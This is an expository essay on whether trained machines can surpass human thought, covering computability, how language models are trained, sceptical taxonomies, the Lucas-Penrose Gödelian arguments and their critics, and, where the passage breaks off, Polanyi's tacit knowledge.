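# Can trained machines surpass human thought? The arguments that they cannot, and the evidence

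## What is claimed, and the kinds of limit it could mean

Arguments that machines cannot match human thought are older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if people who exchange text with it cannot tell it from a person. In the 1955 proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name, John McCarthy and three colleagues conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this assumes learning and intelligence are computable.

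### Three strengths of the claim

"Machines will never surpass human thought" can mean at least three things. The strong claim is that no machine of any design could ever do it. A single machine that did would refute this, whether engineers wrote it by hand, trained it or copied it neuron by neuron from a brain. The middle claim covers only machines that get their abilities by training on data, so only a trained machine could refute it, not a copied brain. The weak claim is that present methods will not produce a machine that surpasses human thought, and only a system built with those methods could refute it.

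The strong form entails the middle one, and the middle one entails the weak one, so a success for present methods would refute all three. A failure supports only the weak form. Someone who concludes from a chatbot's blunder that machines cannot think still has to argue from the weak form to the middle one, and from there to the strong one.

The weak form has its own problem because "present methods" keep changing. A researcher interviewed by Nautilus acknowledges that language models have recently proved mathematical statements that had been open for 50 years. But the researcher adds that these systems are no longer just language models, because they are connected to symbolic systems, programs that work by formal step-by-step logic. The proofs confirm the weak claim if "present methods" means language models alone, but are evidence against it if the term includes these combined systems. A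 fair test therefore has to define beforehand what the method includes.

It also has to define what "matching" people means. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) offers a demanding version of Turing's test, which a machine passes if people, including experts who check its knowledge and reasoning, cannot tell its language from a person's in any context. He concedes that some sceptics would reject even this test.

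### Algorithms and Turing machines

Several of the arguments depend on the mathematical definition of a computer. An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that someone can carry out without insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) adds that the instructions, followed without error, must produce the result in finitely many steps, and that a person must in principle be able to follow them with only pencil and paper. Long multiplication meets these conditions, but the instruction "Think of a good joke" does not, because following it takes insight.

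The phrase "without insight" describes the person who carries out the steps and does not limit what the whole procedure can achieve. A clerk who followed a chess program's instructions on paper would, given a few thousand years, play excellent moves without knowing the rules of chess.

In 1936 Turing replaced the informal idea with an exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a Turing machine as having a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes moves right if it scans a stroke, and writes a stroke and stops if it scans a blank. Turing also described a universal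 machine, which reads another machine's instructions from its own tape and then does whatever that machine would do. Almost every modern digital computer follows this outline.

Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out every algorithm. Turing thought the thesis could not be proved mathematically because "algorithm" is an informal notion, though some later logicians disagree. The best evidence for it is that Church's definition of computability, Turing's and several later ones are very different but cover exactly the same functions. Some functions fall outside that set. For example, no Turing machine can take the description of any other Turing machine and always report correctly whether that machine will ever stop.

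Some philosophers have overstated the Church-Turing thesis. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists Daniel Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland among those who credited Turing with proving that a computer can compute whatever any machine can, or any rule-governed function. Turing proved neither claim. The thesis concerns what a person can do by rote, and it has no implications for what other machines, or brains, can do. Machines that can compute more than Turing's can at least be described coherently. For example, a machine that took one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps within two minutes. It could find out whether another machine ever stops by running that machine and checking whether it stopped. Whether physics permits such a device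 is an open question.

So the thesis cannot show that a computer could reproduce a mind. It also helps the sceptic less than one might expect, because a proof that brains do something uncomputable would set a limit only on Turing machines. The strong form of the sceptic's claim would still need a reason why nobody could build a device that works as brains do.

### How a language model works

Most of the recent arguments concern language models. These are ordinary computer programs, so every limit on Turing machines applies to them, but their behaviour comes from data. Engineers lay out a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training sets the weights. The training text is split into tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one. At each position, the network uses the preceding tokens to calculate a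 probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

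To produce text, the trained model calculates the probabilities for the next token, draws one token accordingly, adds it to the text and starts again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of the single steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Researchers call models of this kind autoregressive.

A model uses a fixed number of layers to compute each token, so if it must answer at once, it can perform only a limited number of successive operations. Chain of thought loosens this limit. The model writes intermediate text that becomes part of its input, much as Turing's clerk works on paper, so it can split a problem too long for one pass into many shorter steps.

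At first, researchers obtained chains of thought by asking for them or by putting worked examples in the prompt. Later, they used reinforcement learning to improve them through training. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts. The model is then no longer trained only to match text that people wrote, so an argument that assumes pure imitation describes only the first stage of training. The method works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. The mathematician Steven Strogatz remarks in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that companies can use mathematics to demonstrate how good their systems are, because they can verify a solution.

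### Thinking like people and outperforming them

A machine can outperform people without thinking as they do. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive, though nobody supposes that it understands quantity. A chess program examines millions of positions where a grandmaster considers a few dozen, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The objection that a machine doesn't really think is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect it to perform worse than people.

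The opposite inference also fails for the same two devices. The calculator does only arithmetic. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and Strogatz's guest in the Quanta Magazine interview, points out that Deep Blue's victory did not necessarily mean its success would carry over to other fields. The philosopher Bai Tongdong adds, in City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*, that the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go without ever deciding that Go mattered. Bai is right, but this did not make AlphaGo easier to beat.

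How a machine works still matters because it can help predict where the machine will fail. Mitchell borrows psychology's distinction between performance and competence. A student who has memorised a textbook solution performs well without competence, and a teacher can discover this by changing the problem slightly. Her example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been reading unconscious signals in people's faces. Mitchell describes a similar case in AI, in which a system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers could still answer when experimenters left the diagrams out, apparently because the wording of the questions correlated with the correct answers.

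*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even very capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. An excellent score on an IQ test does not establish breadth either. Human intuitions about difficulty are a poor guide to what machines can do. According to Moravec's paradox, what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. For example, computers handle complex mathematics, while most robots cannot fold laundry. Mitchell observes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that when machines kept struggling with physical objects, common definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, narrowed to what a person can do at a computer. A machine could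 therefore meet such a definition and still be unable to do physical tasks.

### Five kinds of obstacle

Sceptics also disagree about what would prevent machines from surpassing human thought. Guerzhoy uses the theory of computation to sort their arguments into five kinds.

| Alleged obstacle | The claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems |
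| Intractable | A machine could produce it in principle, but at an unpayable cost | Jerry Fodor's argument that thought must solve the "frame problem" of what a change leaves unaffected |
| Unlearnable | A suitable program may exist, but no feasible amount of data leads a language model to it | Iris van Rooij and colleagues' claimed proof of 2024 |
| Not representable | No setting of the model's weights produces it | The "stochastic parrots" comparison of language models with simple word statistics |
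| Category error | Producing it is not a computational process at all | Bender and Alexander Koller's view that training on text alone cannot lead to meaning |

The kinds of limit correspond roughly to the three strengths of the claim. An argument from uncomputability is meant to establish the strong form. Unlearnability supports the middle form if it holds for every learning method, and the weak form if it holds only for today's language models. A limit on what a model can represent applies to one design. The charge of category error differs from the others in that no output could refute it, because it concerns what the machine is doing, not how well it does it.

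Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many sceptical arguments, including some that sound more sweeping, reduce to claims about learnability. Yann LeCun, for example, argued in 2022 that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal representation of how things behave and what follows from an action. Language models might lack one because they cannot represent it or because training does not produce it. Mathematicians have shown that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so Guerzhoy concludes that the open question is whether a language model can learn a world model from text.

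The finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's sorting rule, since by default he treats claims about missing mechanisms as claims about learnability. A sceptic could object that the approximation theorems allow networks of any size, while the original doubt may concern networks that someone could afford to build. Still, the rule seems reasonable for most of his cases, and it turns vague doubts into claims that experiments can test. For example, Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model. GPT-2 could not do it reliably, but GPT-3, a larger model of the same type, succeeded. Guerzhoy leaves open whether scale alone explains this or whether GPT-3 had learned something like a world model from text.

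A limit proven for one kind of model may not apply to another, as the "stochastic parrots" comparison shows. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, provably cannot add two integers of arbitrary length. Whether a language model shares that weakness depends on how closely it resembles an n-gram model, and Guerzhoy thinks the resemblance is closer early in training than after longer training on more data.

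None of the arguments Guerzhoy examines proves that human-level language is out of reach. The arguments from intractability and unlearnability also depend on an unproven conjecture, P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He uses this dependence against sceptics who believe that people are wholly physical. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either the conjecture is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds the first easier to believe. This reasoning is a little hasty, because intractability concerns how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, and one success at one size does not reveal the growth rate. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, which no laboratory has.

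### Who holds what in 2026

At the confident end, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, wrote in *Nature* that generally intelligent machines already exist by reasonable standards. Strogatz expects that people will very soon no longer be at the cutting edge of mathematics and science. He allows that machines without bodies or a social life might hit a fundamental barrier, but thinks engineers will solve "all that stuff" before long. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing for the Long Now Foundation, rejects the view that a model only imitates intelligence, no matter what it does.

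Mitchell's position is compatible with much of this. She calls it creative when a machine joins two unexpected ideas in mathematics and the result works. But she thinks these systems learn and reason very differently from people, and she doubts that the average worker would have reason to fear even if machines solved every open problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In Scientific American, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI little more than a good marketing slogan, and Bender denies that "artificial intelligence" names a coherent set of technologies.

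In September 2026 the journalist Sara Talpos published interviews in the magazine *Undark* with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026), who writes on learning and technology, says that most of them default to the view that human and artificial intelligence are fundamentally different. He thinks they are fundamentally the same, and complains that the experts describe differences without explaining what produces them. For example, Bender says that people attach meaning to words, and Downes asks how they do that.

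## Gödel's theorem and the claim that understanding is not an algorithm

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas tried to prove that minds differ from machines, a difference that Downes thinks sceptics merely describe. Lucas argued that for every machine there is a sentence of arithmetic that people can see is true but the machine cannot produce. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a second version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If either version is sound, no device that runs an algorithm can fully match a human mind, however it is built or trained.

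### What Gödel proved

Both men rely on a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. The standard system for whole numbers, Peano arithmetic, has axioms such as $x+S(y)=S(x+y)$, where $S(x)$ is the number after $x$. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system proves them all, including 0 = 1.

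In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. He began by turning statements into numbers. If the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 5, the statement "0 = 0" has the codes 1, 5, 1. These become the exponents of successive primes, giving the single number $2^1\times 3^5\times 5^1=2430$. Factorising 2430 recovers the statement. A proof is a list of statements, so it gets a number in the same way.

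Checking a proof is mechanical, and the coding turns the check into a calculation. Arithmetic can therefore express the relation $\mathrm{Proof}_F(x,y)$, which holds when the number $y$ is the code of a proof, in the system $F$, of the statement with code $x$.

The next step makes a statement refer to itself. Take the formula "no number codes a proof of the statement you get by putting the number $x$ into formula number $x$". This formula has a code too, say $b$. Put $b$ in place of $x$. The resulting statement means that the statement you get by putting $b$ into formula number $b$ has no proof, and that statement is the very one just written down. Call it $G$ and its code $g$. Then $G$ is equivalent to

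$$\forall y\;\neg\,\mathrm{Proof}_F(g,y)$$

or, in words, no number codes a proof of $G$ in $F$.

Suppose $F$ did prove $G$. Some number $n$ would code the proof, and $F$ could confirm this by calculation. But $G$ implies that $n$ does not code a proof of $G$, so $F$ would prove a contradiction. So if $F$ is consistent, it does not prove $G$, and since that is what $G$ means, $G$ is true.

This reasoning is elementary enough for $F$ to reproduce, so $F$ proves "if $F$ is consistent, then $G$". If $F$ could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove $G$, which it cannot. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

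*On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) explains that $G$ is equivalent to an ordinary mathematical statement, that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

### Lucas's argument

The logician Emil Post had the basic idea in the 1920s, before Gödel published. Once someone has made a machine, Post wrote, we could prove a theorem that it does not prove. But on reflection he decided that "the conclusion that man is not a machine is invalid". He thought it followed only that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can. Lucas drew the conclusion that Post had rejected. Krajewski's reconstruction of the argument, slightly rearranged here, is as follows.

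1. A machine has a finite number of states and instructions, so it corresponds to a formal system. The statements it puts out as true are the theorems of that system.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic.
3. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence. If it is inconsistent, it is no model of the mind.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that this sentence is true.
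5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot. The same reasoning works against any machine, and therefore the mind is not a machine.

The first premise holds up well, and it also applies to trained models because they are ordinary programs. Lucas accepted in 1961 that a sufficiently complex machine might acquire a mind, but said it would then no longer be a machine, so that part of the dispute is about what the word "machine" means.

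Several critics object to the phrase "produce as true" in premises 1 and 2, because a machine only produces symbols, and truth is something that people understand. Krajewski thinks the argument doesn't need that notion. It could instead ask whether a machine could turn on a green light next to exactly those arithmetical statements that people can recognise as true, even if the machine doesn't understand what the light means.

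### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Premise 4 is much weaker. Gödel's proof shows that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. To assert the sentence outright, a person must also know that the system is consistent. The machine can prove the same conditional, so this proof alone gives the person no advantage. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before the paper came out.

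People do know that some systems are consistent. Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, cites Gerhard Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which uses a principle from outside that system. But a machine with Gentzen's principle among its axioms could give the same proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* also objects that it isn't clear that people can use anything outside their own reasoning to show that they are consistent.

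An outside view may not help with less familiar systems. Krajewski's example is NF, a set theory devised by the philosopher Willard Quine. When Krajewski wrote, it was still an open question whether NF was consistent. A logician can write down the sentence that expresses NF's consistency, but cannot tell from Gödel's proof whether that sentence is true.

Lucas answers that his argument is a dialogue. The mechanist, who claims that some machine is equivalent to a mind, must first vouch that the machine is consistent, or it does not qualify as a candidate. Lucas then asks whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent, and we can dismiss it. If the mechanist says no, there is a statement the machine cannot prove. An inconsistent machine would prove every statement, so this machine is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

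This works only if the mechanist's answers are correct, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is consistent. An honest mechanist may have to say "I don't know", but not knowing whether a machine is consistent is no evidence that it differs from a mind. Krajewski adds that the questioning is mechanical, because a short program could ask for a yes or no and respond just as Lucas does.

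### A machine that cannot identify itself

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that people might be machines without being able to find out which machines they are. To construct the Gödel sentence of their own mind, a person would need to have its program and understand it well. Lucas replies that if a person is a machine, they must be a definite one, so it must be possible in principle to know which. He could call on all the world's mathematicians to help him understand the program, and on computers to translate it into a more readable language.

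Such help might produce the Gödel sentence, since constructing it from a program is routine, but it would not necessarily show that the program is consistent. Krajewski imagines a robot called Luke, descended from many generations of robots that evolved on the Moon, whose mathematical abilities exactly equal Lucas's. Human scientists could have Luke's complete program and still not know what it does. If Luke is consistent, his Gödel sentence is true, but neither he nor Lucas can establish that he is consistent. Engineers already face a smaller version of the scientists' problem with language models. They can list every weight in a model, but nobody can predict from the list every claim the model will make.

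### The objection from human error

The mechanist's other reply is that people are inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem would then not apply to them, because it concerns only consistent systems. People do contradict themselves, even great logicians. Gottlob Frege's system of logic contained a contradiction that went unnoticed until Bertrand Russell found it.

Lucas replied in 1961 that human inconsistencies are mistakes, not settled policies. He argued that people give up one of two contradictory beliefs when someone points out the contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both, along with every other statement. His claim about machines is doubtful. A large program can contain a hidden contradiction for years and still work well, and in some logics a contradiction does not imply every statement. A program can also revise its earlier conclusions, and Putnam noted that Gödel's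 theorem does not apply to programs of that kind.

Turing had already said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. He added that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that does not claim to be infallible. I think this is the most important objection for present-day AI, because no language model comes close to asserting only truths.

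Penrose (1996) accepts that individual mathematicians make errors, but says the errors are correctable. He is concerned with what mathematicians can establish in principle, and he warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. The warning seems exaggerated. Krajewski points out that ordinary mathematics and its applications carried on when paradoxes appeared in set theory around 1900. Also, if Penrose's argument is about an ideal mathematician, it no longer shows directly that any actual person does something non-computable.

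### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think that his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no proof the human mind can conceive will solve, or both.

Suppose that everything people could ever prove is true and that some machine lists exactly those statements. The machine is then consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true but not on the list. Since the list contains everything people could ever prove, people can never prove that sentence. They can escape this limit only if no machine can list exactly what they can prove.

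Gödel did not believe that absolutely unsolvable problems exist, so he accepted the first alternative, that the mind surpasses any machine, though he admitted that he could not prove it. He told the philosopher Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by experience. But he said they could never prove that it was equivalent, or that it produced only correct theorems.

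Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, checks this reasoning in a formal theory with explicit rules for truth, for what a given system can prove, and for what an idealised human mind can prove. Gödel's either-or is a theorem of this theory. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the first alternative cannot be proved in it, although its axioms seem to include everything that Lucas and his allies assume. Koellner notes that he is discussing only the mathematical output of an ideal mind, not creativity or the ability to fall in love.

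The logician George Boolos doubted whether the question is clear enough to be treated this way. It isn't obvious what it means to say that a mind *is* a Turing machine, and saying that a machine could "represent" the mind doesn't explain how it would do so.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's first book repeated Lucas's argument in terms of Turing machines. In his second he tried to remove the need to inspect the machine and find out whether it is sound, that is, whether it proves only truths. The new argument derives the machine's soundness from our own. Penrose restates it like this:

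1. Suppose that a formal system $F$ captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians. He abbreviates this as "I am $F$".
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so $F$ is sound.
3. Add "I am $F$" to $F$ as an axiom and call the result $F'$. On our supposition the new axiom is true, so $F'$ is sound too.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence of $F'$ is true, and $F'$ does not prove it.
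5. But a human has just worked out, from the assumption "I am $F$", that this sentence is true. $F'$ contains both the assumption and all human methods of proof, so it should be able to do the same.
6. This is a contradiction. So I am not $F$, whichever system $F$ may be.

This is cleverer than Lucas's argument because it works even if the code of $F$ is too complicated to follow. I also only have to suppose that I am $F$, without being certain of it.

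In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Feferman found a series of technical errors in Penrose's book. For example, Penrose claimed that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to its axioms always leaves the system consistent. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" added. This system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. But the system's Gödel sentence implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so adding it produces a contradiction.

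Feferman did not think that these errors by themselves ruin Penrose's case, and Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman's more serious doubt concerns how people know that a system is sound. Penrose supposes that they grasp what the system is about and see that its axioms are true, but many philosophers doubt that set theory has a definite subject matter to grasp. Logicians can sometimes justify a system instead by showing that it is consistent if a more trustworthy system is. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen the case against it.

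The philosopher David Chalmers was the only one of Penrose's nine commentators in the journal *Psyche* to discuss the new argument in detail. He objected to step 2. If we know with certainty that our own reasoning is sound, we can derive a contradiction from that knowledge without assuming that we are machines, by reasoning much like that of Gödel's second theorem. The contradiction in step 6 may therefore come from our claim to know our own soundness rather than from the assumption "I am $F$". Chalmers suggested that we may be sound but unable to know it beyond doubt.

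Penrose answered that the problem disappears if we consider only statements that a particular computation never halts. He describes an imaginary mind that asserts all the true statements of this kind and no others. This mind can trust itself without contradiction, because "everything I assert is true" is not a statement of that kind. But the mind is not computable. For an algorithm, the same claim amounts to a claim of its own consistency, which by the second theorem it cannot prove if it is consistent. Penrose's example therefore shows that a non-computable mind could consistently trust itself. Chalmers had questioned whether people can do so with the certainty of a proof, and the example doesn't show that they can.

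Later logicians found another problem with the argument's use of the word "true". The argument applies truth and provability to statements that contain those notions, such as "I am $F$". Without restrictions, this allows paradoxes like "this sentence is not true". Shapiro's *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* says that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if his truth predicate is unrestricted, and that the usual restrictions either break the reasoning or require further presuppositions. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) builds a natural theory that avoids the paradoxes and finds that the argument is invalid in it. Neither side of Gödel's either-or can be proved or refuted in that theory, even with stronger principles about what an ideal mind can prove.

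*Penrose New Argument and Paradox* uses a different method to reach a similar result, that no consistent theory can express Penrose's argument straightforwardly. It also describes a theory in which his general strategy succeeds, but only by exploiting what the paper calls a pathological feature.

Penrose grants that people might run an algorithm that they could never recognise as sound, but he finds it hard to believe that evolution produced one. He argues that our ancestors gained nothing from handling advanced set theory, so natural selection must have favoured a general quality of understanding, which he takes to be non-computable. The claim that selection favoured something general is persuasive, but it could equally have favoured a computable ability to learn. Recent systems that prove open mathematical statements make this easier to believe, since nobody programmed them with a procedure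 for those statements.

### Krajewski's general refutation

One might hope to repair the argument with some theorem other than Gödel's. Krajewski proves that a very wide class of such repairs must fail. Number all Turing machines $M_1, M_2, M_3$ and so on, and call the arithmetical statements that each one accepts its output. Suppose the anti-mechanist has a method, $R$, that answers machine number $n$ with a statement $R(n)$. Krajewski requires three things of it:

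- $R$ is an algorithm.
- $R$ gives an answer to every consistent machine, though it may also answer inconsistent ones.
- Its answer to a consistent machine is a statement outside that machine's output.

The set of all of $R$'s answers is inconsistent. The proof doesn't require the answers to be Gödel sentences or even to be true. Because $R$ is an algorithm, some machine $M_k$ can list all of its answers. If this list were consistent, $R$ would have to answer $M_k$ with a statement $R(k)$ that is not on the list. But $R(k)$ is one of the answers, so it is on the list. The list is therefore inconsistent, and anyone who accepts all the answers contradicts himself.

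Penrose might say that he needs to answer only machines whose output is true. The same proof then shows that at least one of his answers is false.

Lucas's reply is, in effect, to deny the first requirement. Suppose a mechanist adds the Gödel sentence to the machine. This produces a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, which the mechanist can also add, and so on indefinitely. The mechanist can even add the whole infinite series at once and start again. Counting these rounds requires transfinite ordinals, numbers that continue the count beyond infinity, and no algorithm can name all the ones needed. Lucas says that when the names run out, people invent new ones by ingenuity rather than by rule. His critics call this overconfident. Douglas Hofstadter, for example, thought that any human being would eventually become unable to continue.

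Lucas may be right about ingenuity, but then he assumes the non-algorithmic power of the mind that he set out to prove. Krajewski's theorem shows that no systematic method of this type can establish that the mind is not a machine. It does not show that the mind is a machine, and Krajewski does not claim that it does.

### Non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose is a materialist, which Gödel was not and Lucas was only in part. If mathematicians do something that no computation can do, and their brains are physical, then some physical process must be non-computable. Known physics offers no candidate. Lucas himself quotes the computer scientist Thomas Breuel, who says that no known physical process could power a device that computes more than a Turing machine. (Whether a computer can simulate every physical system is a larger question.)

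Penrose therefore looks to an unsettled part of physics, quantum measurement. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a combination of several states at once, and the theory's equations describe how the combination changes over time. When someone makes a measurement, only one outcome appears, apparently at random. Penrose proposes that this "collapse" is a real physical event, governed by an undiscovered, non-computable law connected with gravity. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that the relevant collapses happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells.

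The main physical objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum combinations to last long. They survive only while well isolated, and collisions with surrounding molecules destroy them in a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a combination in a microtubule would last about $10^{-13}$ seconds, while nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs, and that correcting his assumptions gives $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds. They suggested that ordered water and other shielding might extend this time further.

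Even if they are right, long-lasting quantum states would not be enough. An ordinary quantum computer can solve some problems faster than other computers, but it cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Penrose also needs the new law, and there is no experimental evidence for it. Feferman, who disclaimed any competence in physics, called the project quixotic because it replaces the theory that the mind is nothing but computation with the theory that it is nothing but subatomic physics. Even such a law would limit only Turing machines, not devices built to use it.

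### Accurate systems that people trust

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply Gödel's and Turing's methods to AI systems without claiming that the mind is not a machine. They define three properties of systems that either answer a question or abstain.

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
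- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, for every problem that a human can provably solve, it has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three. The simplest version of the proof concerns a system $A$ whose task is to decide whether programs eventually stop, and which itself always stops. Suppose a program runs $A$ on its own code. If $A$ answers "it stops", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate $A$ can never answer "it stops", because that answer would be false. So the program stops, and people who trust $A$ can conclude this by following the same reasoning, but $A$ can never give that answer.

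The limit also applies to problems of finite size. For any accurate, deterministic system and any number of steps $T$, there is a program that does not stop within $T$ steps, and a short proof shows this. The system must abstain on that program unless the system itself runs for nearly $T$ steps. A system retrained to handle that program has the same limit with a different program.

The theorem is correct, but the human advantage in it comes from assuming that $A$ can be trusted. Nothing prevents $A$ from working out that *if* $A$ is accurate, the program stops. People reach the unconditional answer by also assuming that $A$ is accurate, which may be false. Putnam made the same point against Lucas. Panigrahy and Sharan state that human reasoning is prone to error and that their result concerns the worst case, so an accurate and trusted system might still solve a vast number of interesting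 problems.

The theorem does not apply to a system that sometimes errs, as present language models and all mathematicians do. If $A$ has given even one false answer, it is not accurate by this definition. People who know that $A$ errs also cannot infer that the awkward program stops, because $A$ may have answered wrongly about that program.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to some systems that err. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability $p$, the true probability that the program halts is within 0.25 of $p$, and likewise for "does not halt". For each calibrated system that always finishes running, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it. An ordinary program without randomness either halts or does not, so a calibrated system can give the wrong answer about it at most a quarter of the time.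 The extended result therefore does not cover a system that is usually wrong about even one such program.

### What a sound Gödelian argument would mean for performance

If Lucas were right, then for each consistent machine there would be at least one arithmetical sentence that a person could establish and the machine could not. Lucas never claimed more than this. He complains that critics credit him with trying to prove the mind better than all computers, when he claims only that he can show, for each particular machine, that he is different from it.

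We can infer little about general ability from such a difference. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he does not, it may well be true, and everyone else can consistently assert it, but that would not show that Lucas was worse than his colleagues at mathematics.

The sentences a machine cannot prove also matter little for most uses of mathematics. According to Feferman, all the mathematics used in science appears to fit into a system no harder to justify than Peano arithmetic. A machine confined to that system could not prove its own Gödel sentence, but it could still, in principle, prove every theorem that a physicist or engineer needs. Gödel's theorem does not settle whether it could find those proofs in a reasonable time.

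Penrose's conclusion is broader, because he thinks that machines lack understanding altogether. But even if understanding is non-computable, it need not produce better results. The philosopher David Boyer observed in 1983 that everything a person says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program could reproduce all of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replied that the question concerns what a living person could still do as well as what he has done. That is a fair defence of his thesis about the mind, but it doesn't rule out a machine that does better than people on every problem anyone ever gives it.

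## Tacit knowledge, meaning and the body

Lucas and Penrose looked for the limits of machines in arithmetic, where computers are strongest. Other sceptics begin with skills that most people use without effort but cannot explain, such as riding a bicycle or recognising a friend. If programming a machine means telling it what to do, it seems that nobody could program one to do what nobody can explain.

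The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of a cyclist who can ride with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. He explains such cases by the difference between attending to something and relying on it. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on his awareness of the bat, and if he looks at the bat instead, he misses the stroke. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that a person relies on details he cannot list. Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. The subjects soon anticipated the shocks, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before a shock.

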